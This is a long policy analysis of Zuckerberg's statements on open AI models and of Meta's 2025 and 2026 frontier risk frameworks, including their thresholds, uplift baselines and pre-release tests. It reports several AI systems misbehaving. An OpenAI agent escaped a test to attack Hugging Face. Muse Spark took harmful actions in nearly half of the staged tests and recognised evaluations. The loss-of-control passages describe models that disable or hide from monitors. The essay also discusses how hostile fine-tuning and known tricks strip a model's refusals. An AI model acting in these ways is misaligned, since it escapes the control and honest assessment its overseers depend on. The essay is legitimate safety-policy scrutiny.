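The most damaging objection comes from Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The column says Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would deal with a harm that society can't learn from and then correct, such as an engineered pandemic. It also notes that his policy proposals, including faster data-centre construction and legal protection for distillation, suit Meta. Meta's interest in these proposals is a reason to read him warily, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

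Some of the doubt came from within Meta. The month before, Dawn Song, its vice president of AI research, had signed a statement asking the US government for a framework for slowing AI development. According to Platformer, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it.

Zuckerberg's letter partly addresses the risk of pandemics. He wants governments to control the physical production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. Both measures would help regardless of what Meta released. But he doesn't propose delaying any release until they are in place, so a dangerous model could be public long before then.

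The two sides also drew different lessons from an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. An internal OpenAI agent broke in during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Zuckerberg pointed out that Hugging Face had used widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities. The Platformer column concluded that if developers can't contain their agents even in tests, they need more caution and control. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar argument in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). He noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies at least three times, and asked why anyone expected to control something far more capable. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development.

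Zuckerberg has a point. Keeping the attacking agent inside a laboratory had not made it safe, and open models helped the victim, Hugging Face. But those models were already available. The incident gives no reason to think Hugging Face would have been better off if everyone had been able to download the model that attacked it.

Other critics agreed with Zuckerberg about openness but distrusted Meta. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has campaigned against Meta's business model, said it "unfortunately" had to agree with him about open source and decentralisation. Its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if they were fully open. Austin (2026), formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, found the letter refreshing at first glance but wondered which Mark Zuckerberg had written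 it. An essay in Tech Policy Press supported his rejection of a single superintelligence but objected that billions of personal agents would still depend on infrastructure controlled by a handful of companies.

In interviews, Zuckerberg mostly restated his priorities. In Axios's *Zuckerberg*, published the same day as the letter, he said he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. In September 2026 he said on Heath's podcast, *Sources*, that it was "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models and not release them. According to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he added, "It's not that everything we do is open source either." Neither answer addresses an irreversible catastrophe.

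### The statements as commitments

Outsiders could hold Meta to a commitment if Zuckerberg had said what would trigger it, how Meta would measure the trigger, who would decide, and what Meta would then do, but his statements cover some of these points more fully than others.

| Statement | Trigger | Measure | Decider | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 interview | A qualitative change that makes release irresponsible | None | "We" | Do not open the model |
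| 2025 letter | New safety concerns from superintelligence | None | "We" | Be careful |
| July 2025 earnings call | Approaching superintelligence; also size and help to competitors | None | Meta | Keep some models closed |
| 2026 letter, on biological and chemical risk | Harmful examples | None | "We" | Adjust strategy |
| 2026 letter, on self-improvement | Any indication of harmful behaviour | None | Laboratories together | Coordinate and adjust |
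| 2026 letter, on oversight | A release that fails the safety criteria | Criteria approved by the board | Independent directors | Review; consequence of failure not stated |
| September 2026 interview | None | None | None | Keep some work closed |

The April 2024 statement is the clearest about what Meta would do, since Zuckerberg said that the company would not open such a model. But it applies only if Meta itself feels that release would be irresponsible. The promise of board oversight is the most specific, and Meta would break it by releasing a model that the directors had not reviewed. The other statements keep open the option of withholding models, but they are so loose that it is hard to imagine a release that would contradict them.

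Zuckerberg's reason for being vague with Patel was that nobody can list every harm in advance. That is true, and it justifies using judgement about unforeseen dangers, but it doesn't explain why he couldn't name a few that people had already described. Patel's example of a model that rescues a failed smallpox culture was specific enough that Meta could have said in 2024 that it would never publish the weights of such a system.

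### Whether the 2025 and 2026 letters can both hold

The two letters seem to give opposite advice about releasing a very capable and dangerous model. The 2025 letter gives the danger as a reason to be selective about publishing weights, but by 2026 Zuckerberg thinks the greater danger comes from a laboratory that keeps a powerful model to itself.

The letters are compatible if distributing superintelligence doesn't mean publishing its weights. Zuckerberg already separated the two in 2025, when he wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible but be careful about open source. A company that sells access to a closed model isn't keeping it for itself in the sense he condemns. The Next Web also noted that the distribution he champions comes through a Meta product, not downloadable weights. This is the most natural reading of the letters, and it fits Meta's launch of Muse Spark as a closed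 model in April 2026.

On this reading, though, much of Zuckerberg's argument about power is weaker. If billions of people depend on agents that run on Meta's computers, Meta can change, limit or withdraw those agents. Its users would be in the position he says he resented when Apple controlled what his company could build. A private mode would stop Meta from reading their information, but it wouldn't give them control of the model. If Meta blocked dangerous requests, it would be restricting what individuals can do, which he says leads towards centralisation.

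Delaying publication could also reconcile the letters. Meta might keep a new model closed while defenders prepared for it, then publish the weights once the model was no longer far ahead of what everyone else had. Zuckerberg's remarks about a period of government advantage, and about taking more time when American laboratories have a long lead, fit such a schedule, but he never proposes one. Whether Meta separates access from weights or delays publication, it needs criteria for deciding which weights to publish and when. Zuckerberg gives the directors the power to approve those criteria, but he doesn't set them out in the letter.

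## The risk thresholds that are supposed to stop a release

In their April 2024 interview, Patel asked Zuckerberg to write down in advance which finding would rule out open release. Meta's 2025 framework is the closest the company has come to an answer. Meta wrote it in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI developers that it had signed in May 2024. The framework sorts models into three ratings and attaches an action to each. It was the first time Meta had described circumstances in which it would not release a model. In April 2026, Meta rewrote the ratings and the actions, and "do not release" is no longer one of the actions.

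### From a catastrophe to a rating

Meta's "outcomes-led" approach starts with the harm and works back to the model. Meta says it chose this approach because a model's abilities change quickly, while the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent stay much the same. It also doesn't want to call a model dangerous merely because it has a skill that someone could misuse, since that is true of most useful skills in chemistry or programming.

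An example from the 2025 framework shows how Meta gets from a catastrophe to a decision:

1. Meta names a catastrophic outcome. In this case, AI breaks into a large company's network without human help, even though the company follows the best security practice.
2. It describes a threat scenario that could produce the outcome. The AI gets into the network, finds sensitive data, widens its access and copies the data out, so that an attacker can demand a ransom or steal trade secrets. The attack costs far less than hiring criminals on the black market, or takes little time.
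3. It identifies the enabling capabilities that a model would need. Here the model must reliably solve difficult capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a test system to find a hidden string of text, as well as a professional does.
4. It tests the model for those capabilities. If they are strong enough, it investigates whether the model could make the scenario possible, and then rates the risk as moderate, high or critical.
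5. It takes the action attached to the rating.

Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria. Meta must be able to trace a path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it. The harm must be devastating and large in scale. It must be "net new", meaning that people cannot cause it with existing means. Its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. An outcome that fails any of these criteria has no threat scenario, so it cannot raise a model's rating, however serious it is.

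In 2025, Meta described each scenario as an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. Meta reasoned that if a model did not "uniquely enable" that part, nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe, because a barrier would remain. But a model can help with many steps without being indispensable to any of them. Suppose an attack has four independent steps and a novice has a 20 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all four is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 625. If a model raises the chance for each step to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or about 1 in 8. The attack is then 81 times as likely to succeed, even though the novice already had some chance of completing each step without the model.

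### Release, do not release, stop

Under its 2025 framework, Meta rated a model high risk if it gave significant uplift towards a threat scenario but did not enable anyone to carry it out. The action for such a model was "Do not release". Meta would limit access to a core research team, protect the model against theft, and add safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate. If a model gave no significant uplift, Meta rated it moderate risk, and the action was "Release".

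The ban on releasing models rated high therefore lasted only until the safeguards worked. Meta gave no figure for significant uplift because it thought the science of testing was too immature, and it left the final judgement to senior staff. It also said it would weigh benefits as well as risks for any model rated below critical, including those rated high, but it didn't say how much benefit could make up for a given level of risk.

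Meta would rate a model critical if it would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment setting. The prescribed action was "Stop development". Meta would limit access to a small number of experts and protect the model from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attached no such condition to security for models rated high, so its promise was firmer for the less dangerous models, even though the cost of security should matter least when theft would do the most damage.

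Stopping development meant pausing it while Meta added safeguards and looked for other barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If Meta found such a barrier, it would write new scenarios, test the model again and assign a new rating. Otherwise, it would not resume development until it had adequate safeguards.

Checking for other barriers is sensible, since a weapon design may be useless to someone without a laboratory. But the procedure also let Meta change the threshold after a model had crossed it, and a company that had spent heavily on a model would have a strong motive to find another barrier.

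Read literally, the definitions also gave no rating to a model that could carry out a complete cyberattack if a competitor's model could do so too. The critical rating did not apply because the model did not uniquely enable the attack. The high rating did not apply either, because it covered only models that did not enable any scenario. In practice, Meta would probably have rated such a model high.

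The cyber outcomes also set a demanding standard. A model that could break into an ordinary hospital but not a fully patched corporate network would not have matched the scenario above, although attacks on weakly protected organisations can cost lives.

### The April 2026 rewrite

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the 2026 framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous". Some of the changes make the rules stricter.

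| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks | The same, plus loss of control | Tighter |
| Models | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Adds a computing threshold and models as advanced as one Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards | Tighter |
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | The same, or continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario | Tighter |
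| Action at critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" | Looser |
| Access at critical | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" | Looser |
| High | Significant uplift towards a scenario, without enabling it | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Tighter |
| Action at high | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Looser wording, similar effect |
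| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | No significant uplift | Could not substantially contribute to a scenario | Similar |
| Action at moderate | "Release" | "Deploy" | Less emphasis on release |
| Comparison for "net new" | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI | Tighter |

In its 2026 glossary, Meta says a model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor in a given outcome" and uniquely enables if it is "an essential controlling factor". If a chemist could eventually learn from published papers how to purify a toxin, and a model cut the work from a year to a month, the model would be a material factor but hardly an essential one. More models will meet the standard for substantially contributing than the one for uniquely enabling.

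Meta's adoption of "substantially contribute" is a smaller change than its change log suggests. The log describes the phrase as the new main standard for both the high and critical thresholds. At the high threshold, Meta already used "significant uplift," which means something similar, though the new wording closes a gap by covering a dangerous model even when a rival model is equally dangerous. At the critical threshold, "uniquely enable" still applies to the risks of deployment, and the lower standard of "substantially contribute" applies only to risks that arise while Meta is still developing the model.

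For chemical and biological weapons, those risks include theft of the weights. A model that would help a novice after release would also help a novice with a stolen copy. In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that most technology companies were far from able to prevent such a theft. If he was right, and Meta is one of those companies, almost every model rated high for biological risk should also be rated critical. Meta presumably counts theft only when it is likely enough, but the framework doesn't specify how likely it must be.

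The 2026 cyber scenarios address much of the complaint about demanding standards. The target now needs only typical security for its kind, so an ordinary hospital would count. The AI need only contribute substantially to the break-in, whereas in 2025 it had to automate the whole operation. But Meta now also requires that the attack cause large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss", without defining either amount.

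The new action for high-risk models changes little, because under both versions Meta may release such a model once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. On paper, Meta now needs stronger evidence, since the safeguards must be "defined, implemented and validated". For chemical and biological risks, Meta also says it won't deploy a high-risk model externally without "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack.

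*Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder, without safeguards, reached the high threshold for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower in every area. It offered the model in October 2026 through its developer interface and its coding product. Under the 2025 framework, Meta would have labelled the model "Do not release" without safeguards, then allowed the same release once it added them. Meta was cautious here in adding protection because it could not exclude a high rating.

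The change to the critical rating matters more. In 2025, a critical rating triggered an automatic pause. In the 2026 table of ratings, Meta says it will continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but doesn't define acceptable. The explanation below the table is stricter, saying Meta will continue only after completing its risk assessments and validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta adds that the necessary limits on access are incompatible with active development, which requires a larger team to work with the model.

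The explanation therefore still includes a conditional halt, but the action listed in the table does not. If Meta kept developing a critical model, critics could cite the explanation to object, and Meta could cite the table in its defense. Meta promises to justify future changes in its change log, but the entry for April 2026 gives no reason for dropping "Stop" or "Do not release".

The framework also covers more models than it did in 2025. Meta then limited it to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a dangerous model could have gone unreviewed because a competitor had built a better one. The 2026 definition includes any model likely to be as advanced as one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards. It therefore covers a later, cheaper model with the same dangerous abilities.

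Meta is less strict about small changes to a model. If it adds tools or further training that it considers "non-material", it presumes the existing rating still applies, even if the changes increase a dangerous ability. Several such changes could add up to a large difference. Meta requires a new risk report when changes materially increase relevant abilities, but it gives only examples of what counts as material.

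### Loss of control

Loss of control is the largest addition in the 2026 framework. Meta defines it as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could significantly affect the world, and have no practical way to regain that power. Meta assumes that a system outside human control would eventually fail to perform as intended and cause catastrophic harm, so it looks for failures of existing human controls rather than trying to list every disaster that might follow.

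It sets thresholds for the failure of two controls: people's ability to judge a model's safety before deployment and to monitor it afterwards. In one scenario for the first control, AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them. In another, a model behaves differently in tests than in use, perhaps because it recognises the tests. The scenarios for monitoring include a model that disables its monitors and one that hides its behaviour from them.

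This answers a serious criticism of the 2025 framework, which covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. In the April 2024 interview, Zuckerberg largely passed over Patel's question about a model that deceives its developers. Two years later, Meta had made such deception a possible reason to rate a model's risk as high or critical.

The monitoring threshold, however, suits a closed service much better than a public download. Meta asks whether the AI could escape its monitors, but once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without those monitors, even if it has no tendency to evade them.

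Meta's thresholds leave out two related dangers because Meta considers the methods for assessing them too immature. The first is that people gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer oversee the systems effectively. The second is that an AI system escapes containment by copying its own weights, acquiring money or computing power, or replicating itself. Replication matters especially for open release because anyone who downloads the model could run it on a machine without Meta's controls. Meta lists both dangers as subjects for further research, along with radiological and nuclear weapons and AI control of drones and other physical machines.

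### What the ratings mean for open weights

Neither version has a rating that specifically bans open release, because "release" in the 2025 version and "deploy" in the 2026 version both cover more than publishing weights. The strongest restriction on open weights comes from several provisions of the 2026 framework combined.

Meta first rates a model's risk without safeguards. If the risk is high, safeguards must reduce it to moderate in the setting where Meta plans to deploy the model. For open weights, Meta also considers attackers who can continue the training. Suppose a model could help a novice grow a pathogen. Meta trains it to refuse such requests, adds a filter to block dangerous answers, and closes the accounts of people who keep trying. These measures might reduce the risk of a closed service to moderate. But if Meta publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can leave out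 the filter and fine-tune the model to stop refusing. The risk would then be high again, so Meta shouldn't publish them.

The same model can therefore be acceptable as a closed service and unacceptable as a download. Meta's definition of critical risk includes risks it cannot mitigate in the proposed setting, yet Meta allows itself to deploy a critical model after mitigating the risk. These rules are compatible because Meta can change the setting, for instance by replacing a planned open release with a closed one.

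Read strictly, these provisions bar Meta from publishing a model whose risk is rated high before safeguards are applied, unless it has safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Keeping certain knowledge out of the training data, as Zuckerberg suggested to Patel, might withstand fine-tuning better than refusals, but if it worked, the model might never be rated high. Meta's examples of safeguards in 2025 included filtering misuse, screening users against sanctions lists and blocking access from some places, all of which depend on control over access to the model.

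Meta never states this conclusion as a rule. It says it would "consider" attackers who can continue training a model, which is weaker than saying that safeguards must withstand them. It also leaves largely to judgement whether safeguards are "sufficient", though it gives some numerical examples for particular tests. An outsider could use the framework to argue that a release was wrong, but would have trouble proving that Meta had breached it.

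A low risk rating doesn't require Meta to release a model's weights either. In 2025, Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". In the corresponding passage of the 2026 framework, Meta still praises the transparency of shared weights but no longer states that intention. It adds that deployment decisions may depend on factors outside the framework, so it could keep even a moderate-risk model closed.

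By October 2026, Meta was calling its rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. When it announced Muse Spark Open, Meta said it had evaluated the model under the framework, covering "the most severe risks", and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It referred readers to a post called "Developing capable models responsibly" for details of the framework and the particular considerations that open weights raise.

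The announcement doesn't list any changes from the April version, so the new name alone isn't evidence that the rule for open weights became stricter or looser. It also doesn't say whether Muse Spark Open's risk was moderate before safeguards or only with them. If the risk was already moderate, Meta's extra safety training was a precaution, and the release fits the April framework even if people remove the training's effects. If Meta relied on that training to lower the risk from high to moderate, the release fits only if the training still works after the fine-tuning that Meta invites in the announcement.

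### Uplift compared with what?

All these ratings depend on how much a model adds to what people could do without it. That baseline could be a world with no AI or one where people use a competitor's model. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

In 2025, Meta called an outcome net new if it "cannot currently be realized as described" with "existing tools and resources". Meta had also said that it might remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria. Read literally, the 2025 framework let Meta drop a danger from consideration because another company's AI model had already made it possible. For example, if a competitor's model allowed a novice to make a certain weapon, that model would count as an existing tool and the outcome would no longer be net new.

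The 2026 framework closes that loophole by asking whether people could cause the outcome "with existing tools and resources but without access to general-purpose AI". A catastrophe therefore stays on the list even if a competitor's chatbot already makes it possible.

But this criterion determines only which outcomes Meta considers. To measure how much a model contributes to them, Meta may run an uplift study, which compares a group that uses the model with a control group that doesn't. In the 2026 glossary, the control group has only existing resources, such as "textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Meta therefore includes existing AI in the baseline when it measures what its own model adds, although it leaves AI out when it decides which outcomes to consider.

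Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose 5 per cent of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with textbooks and the internet, 30 per cent do so with a competitor's model, and 35 per cent do so with Meta's new model. If *p* is the share who succeed, the uplift is

uplift = *p*(with Meta's model) − *p*(baseline).

The model's uplift is 30 percentage points compared with a world without AI, as novices' success rate rises sevenfold from 5% to 35%. That looks like a substantial contribution, so Meta would rate the model high risk. Compared with the competitor's model, which gives novices a 30% success rate, the uplift is only 5 points. Meta could reasonably call that insubstantial, rate the model moderate risk and publish it.

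The next developer can then compare its model with Meta's. If five more developers each add 5 points, the success rate reaches 60 per cent, although each release added little. Meta's earlier models could raise the baseline in the same way, because Meta compares each new model with them as well as with other companies' models.

There is a good argument for comparing a model with its rivals. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model and remove its refusals, Meta prevents very little harm by keeping its own model private. Measured against a world without AI, even a model weaker than those already available might rate as high risk. If Meta withheld it for that reason, it would give up the benefits of openness for almost no gain in safety.

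That argument works only for rivals whose weights are public. A closed model may be just as capable, but its developer can still block requests and ban users. Suppose 30 per cent of novices would succeed with the competitor's closed model if it had no such controls, but only 10 per cent succeed with them in place. If people can remove the safeguards from Meta's open model, it then adds 25 percentage points to that 10 per cent. Meta's definition of a control group doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, and the difference could determine whether a release is safe.

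The cyber scenarios have a similar ambiguity. In 2025, Meta compared the cost of an AI attack with black-market prices. In 2026, it compares the cost and time with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". The glossary defines Frontier AI as a model that "we are developing for deployment", which taken literally would remove only Meta's own models from the baseline and leave every competitor's. Meta probably meant a world without any advanced AI, since the literal definition makes little sense in a description of the wider world.

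Besides uplift studies, Meta uses comparisons between models and human experts, whose results don't change when competitors release new models. But Meta still has to decide whether a model is a "material factor" when an attacker could have used another one, and the framework doesn't settle that question.

Publishing both results would help outsiders tell whether a model had passed because it was harmless or because other companies had already published something just as dangerous. The comparison with a world without AI would show how much danger had accumulated, and the comparison with models that anyone can download would show what Meta's release added. In October 2026, Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model, a claim that does not rule out equally capable foreign ones. If those exist, the choice of baseline might affect Muse Spark Open's rating.

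### Superintelligence is not a trigger

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 framework makes superintelligence a reason to withhold a model. The new title that appeared in October includes the word, but the release notice for Muse Spark Open mentions only thresholds for severe risks. Yet Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years", according to his 2026 letter, published by Meta.

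The thresholds are better in one respect for not mentioning superintelligence, because a threshold for biological risk can stop a dangerous model that falls well short of it. Patel's model that rescues a failed smallpox culture is close to one of the 2026 scenarios, in which people of low or moderate skill learn to complete complex biological work. Meta would have a reason to rate such a model high risk even if it were mediocre at law or mathematics.

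The approach works less well for dangers that nobody has foreseen. Meta includes a catastrophe only if the company can trace a path to it and simulate part of that path. In the 2025 letter, Zuckerberg warned that superintelligence would raise novel safety concerns, and a concern may be novel because nobody knows how to simulate it yet. In a footnote to the 2026 framework, Meta acknowledges that it cannot anticipate every threat scenario.

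Meta's 2026 definition of critical partly fills this gap, because it mentions "novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". Meta's inability to assess a risk can therefore count against a model, which is the right approach to a system far beyond human ability. But the phrase appears in a sentence about models that uniquely enable a known threat scenario, so it isn't clear whether an unfamiliar danger would be enough on its own.

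Harm that builds up slowly also falls outside the framework, since it is neither immediate nor clearly impossible to remedy. Meta says it handles such risks through other safety processes. The framework therefore excludes much of what Mowshowitz feared in 2024, when he described companies gradually handing authority to AI agents under competitive pressure. It also excludes the danger Zuckerberg stressed most in the 2026 letter, because no threshold addresses whether a powerful model gives too much power to a company that keeps it to itself.

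## How a model is tested before its weights are released

Meta's risk ratings depend on tests, which vary with how Meta plans to release the model. Someone who has the weights can do more with the model than a customer who can only send requests, so testers have to try more when Meta plans to release the weights.

### What the testers try

In the 2026 framework, Meta first tests a model without safeguards to set its rating, then adds safeguards and tests whether they work. The early tests are simple and meant to rule out danger. A model that does badly on them needs no further study in that area, but if it does well, Meta moves on to harder exercises, uplift studies or attacks by human specialists.

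For cybersecurity tests, the testers prepare a model more extensively when outsiders will have more access to it. If only Meta's staff will use the model, the testers assess the base model. If the public will use it through an app or a paid interface, the testers also give it tools and a scaffold, which is software that lets a model plan, run commands and react to the results. If Meta intends to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, the testers do all of this and fine-tune it.

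Testers can fine-tune a model in two ways. They can train it to stop refusing requests, which produces a "helpful-only" version and reveals what the model already knows. They can also train it to become better at something dangerous, for instance by having it practise on hundreds of hacking exercises. Meta calls this domain-specific capability training. It says testers may use helpful-only versions, but *will* use capability training whenever Meta is considering releasing the weights, to estimate the upper limit of what the model could do.

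The result is only the best score Meta's team managed to get. Meta doesn't say how much data, computing power or time the team must use, and people who download the model may later have better methods. To avoid underestimating a model, testers let it keep working until more effort stops helping, and they read the records of its attempts to look for failures that would be easy to fix. Meta also withholds some tests from the teams that train the model, so that they can't tune it to the questions.

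### The 75 per cent cut-off for hacking

Meta's clearest numerical cut-off concerns simple capture-the-flag exercises. Each has a single target with minimal defences and takes only a few steps to solve. The model works without guidance, and Meta records its pass@10, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model scores below 75 per cent in every category of exercise, Meta concludes that its cyber risk is moderate or lower and requires no harder tests.

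If the model reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high for the planned kind of release and won't go ahead until it has finished the harder tests. (One of the written rules seems to have this backwards, since it sends models that score "below" the threshold on to harder tests, but the other rules make the intention clear.)

The cut-off is stricter than it looks. Suppose every exercise in a category is equally difficult and the model solves one with probability *p* on each attempt. Then

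pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>.

This reaches 75 per cent when *p* is about 0.13. A model can therefore trigger the harder tests even if it fails 87 per cent of the time, which is reasonable for an early warning.

But the score also depends on how the model's successes are spread. If a model solves 14 of the 20 exercises in a category every time and never solves the other six, its pass@10 is 70 per cent and it is not given the harder tests. Ten attempts is also an arbitrary number. A model with a 12 per cent chance of success per attempt has a pass@10 of 72 per cent, which is below the cut-off, but in 50 attempts it would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. A person running downloaded weights can make those 50 attempts for little more than the cost of electricity. Repeated failures might alert the owner of a live network, but not if the attacker is searching for flaws in their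 own copy of the software.

The harder tests resemble real attacks. In one, the model has to get into a network of several machines, gain wider access, move between machines and reach its objective while avoiding basic detection. In another, it has to find and exploit a serious flaw in a large, real codebase. Meta says a high rating requires "reliable and consistent success", but one of its examples is a model that completes a single network exercise within ten attempts without setting off an alert. The example is the more cautious standard because a model could receive a high rating without succeeding consistently.

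It still lets through a model that breaks in but sets off an alarm. At a hospital where nobody watches the alarms at night, that attack might succeed. Meta's threat scenario covers targets with security typical of their kind, so the tests need to include badly monitored networks as well as ones with standard defences.

### The criteria for biology and for misbehaviour

Meta's published percentages for biology measure a model's safeguards rather than its abilities. To judge whether a model is dangerous without safeguards, Meta compares its results with those of human experts and looks for evidence that it removes obstacles for an attacker. If the model is dangerous, Meta then uses the percentages to decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

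Meta's example uses BioTIER, a set of test questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that includes information useful for making biological weapons. Meta requires the model to refuse or respond safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent "against all adversarial attacks within a typical adversarial attack portfolio", meaning a collection of known tricks for getting past refusals. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models or riskier releases.

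A model could meet the first criterion while answering one in five hazardous questions asked directly, and the second while answering three in five asked using a known trick. If each attempt with the trick had an independent 60 per cent chance of working, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 94 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, but an attacker can also reword the question.

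The second criterion is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model must resist each attack on 40 per cent of questions, or that there must be 40 per cent of questions on which the model resists every attack in the collection. The latter is much harder to satisfy, because a question doesn't count if any one attack works on it.

These figures make more sense for a closed service, where Meta can suspend an account that keeps asking about pathogens, than for open weights. Meta doesn't say whether a "typical" collection of attacks includes fine-tuning. If it doesn't, a model could meet both criteria and still lose nearly all its refusals to fine-tuning soon after release.

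Meta also gives example limits for loss of control. It wants a model to score at least 40 per cent on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. Agentic Misalignment places a model in staged situations where it can take harmful actions, and the model may do so at most 50 per cent of the time. These limits apply once a model reaches certain abilities, such as reliably completing programming tasks that take a professional two hours, and Meta treats the results as one part of a wider judgement. Even so, a 50 per cent limit on harmful actions is very loose.

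### An invented model on both routes

In this invented example, a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon before safeguards are added, so Meta rates it high for biology however it is released. With tools and a good scaffold, the model solves simple hacking exercises on 11 per cent of attempts, rising to 16 per cent after capability training. For simplicity, all the exercises are equally difficult.

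| Step | Closed service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Success per hacking attempt | 11% | 16%, after capability training |
| Success within ten attempts | 69% | 83% |
| Initial cyber rating | Moderate or lower | Provisionally high |
| Harder hacking tests | Not required | Completes one network exercise undetected |
| Final cyber rating before safeguards | Moderate or lower | High |
| Safe responses to hazardous biology questions | 96%, with filters | 86%, from trained refusals alone |
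| Safe responses under known tricks | 60%, with filters | 45%, from trained refusals alone |
| Safe responses after hostile fine-tuning | Not applicable | 3% |
| Outcome | Meta can release it | Meta should keep the weights private |

A gain of five percentage points per attempt is enough to move the model past the hacking cut-off, because the difference grows over ten attempts. If Meta keeps the weights closed, it never gives the model the network exercise that the model would have passed after more training. Skipping the exercise is defensible as long as customers can't train the model and nobody steals the weights.

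In biology, the trained refusals meet the 80 and 40 per cent criteria even without filters. Testers who stopped there could approve the weights for release. Only hostile fine-tuning shows that these refusals won't last, so the release decision depends on whether Meta includes that test and takes the result into account.

If Meta launches a closed model as a chatbot and decides six months later to publish its weights, the earlier ratings are no longer enough, because they apply only to a version that nobody had retrained.

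### What Meta has published about the Muse models

Under the 2026 framework, Meta promises a preparedness report for every release of a covered model, whether closed or open. The report should give the test results, explain how testers drew out the model's abilities, compare the model with similar ones, describe the safeguards and justify the decision. Meta may remove trade secrets and sensitive details but says it will explain why as far as it can.

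Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, covers the first closed model in the series. Meta found that Muse Spark's biological knowledge and its ability to troubleshoot laboratory work were well above those of human experts. Before safeguards, Meta rated the model high for chemical and biological risk and moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control. With safeguards, it rated the model moderate or lower in all three areas.

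Meta also tested Muse Spark on obstacles that hold back real attackers. The model scored 67 per cent on chemical threats, 50 per cent on biological threats and 92 per cent on carrying out an attack, while an unnamed open model scored 53, 56 and 92 per cent. Meta rated Muse Spark high even though it could have argued that the model added little to what people could already download. This suggests that Meta was not using rival models to excuse its own.

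The deployed Meta AI service, which runs on Muse Spark, responded safely to 98 per cent of the BioTIER questions, above the 80 per cent criterion. That score is for the whole service, including the system that refuses dangerous requests before or after the model handles them, so Meta could not assume the same score for Muse Spark's weights alone.

Meta's assessment of Muse Spark "does not include malicious fine-tuning scenarios" because it assumes that users cannot get the weights. This is the most important omission for open release, since it means Meta did not measure how dangerous an attacker could make the model with further training. Meta did test a helpful-only version, which lacks trained refusals. It did not fully assess whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new biological weapons, and left that for a later deployment that might call for it. These choices are consistent with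 a closed release, but the report can't support a decision to publish the weights.

In hacking tests, Muse Spark solved 65 per cent of the exercises in the Cybench benchmark on its first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder benchmark that requires attacks in several stages. Irregular, the security firm that owns CyScenarioBench, also tested the model and reported in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it had solid basic knowledge of the field. The results support Meta's moderate rating for the closed service, but they don't show what specialised training would have added.

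Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7 per cent of the Agentic Misalignment tests, just under Meta's limit of 50 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took none. On MASK, Muse Spark scored 89 per cent, well above the required 40.

Another outside tester, Apollo Research, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model Apollo had tested before. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or hide what it can do. Meta investigated and found that this recognition affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities. It also found almost no sign that the model recognised Meta's internal tests of those capabilities. But Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

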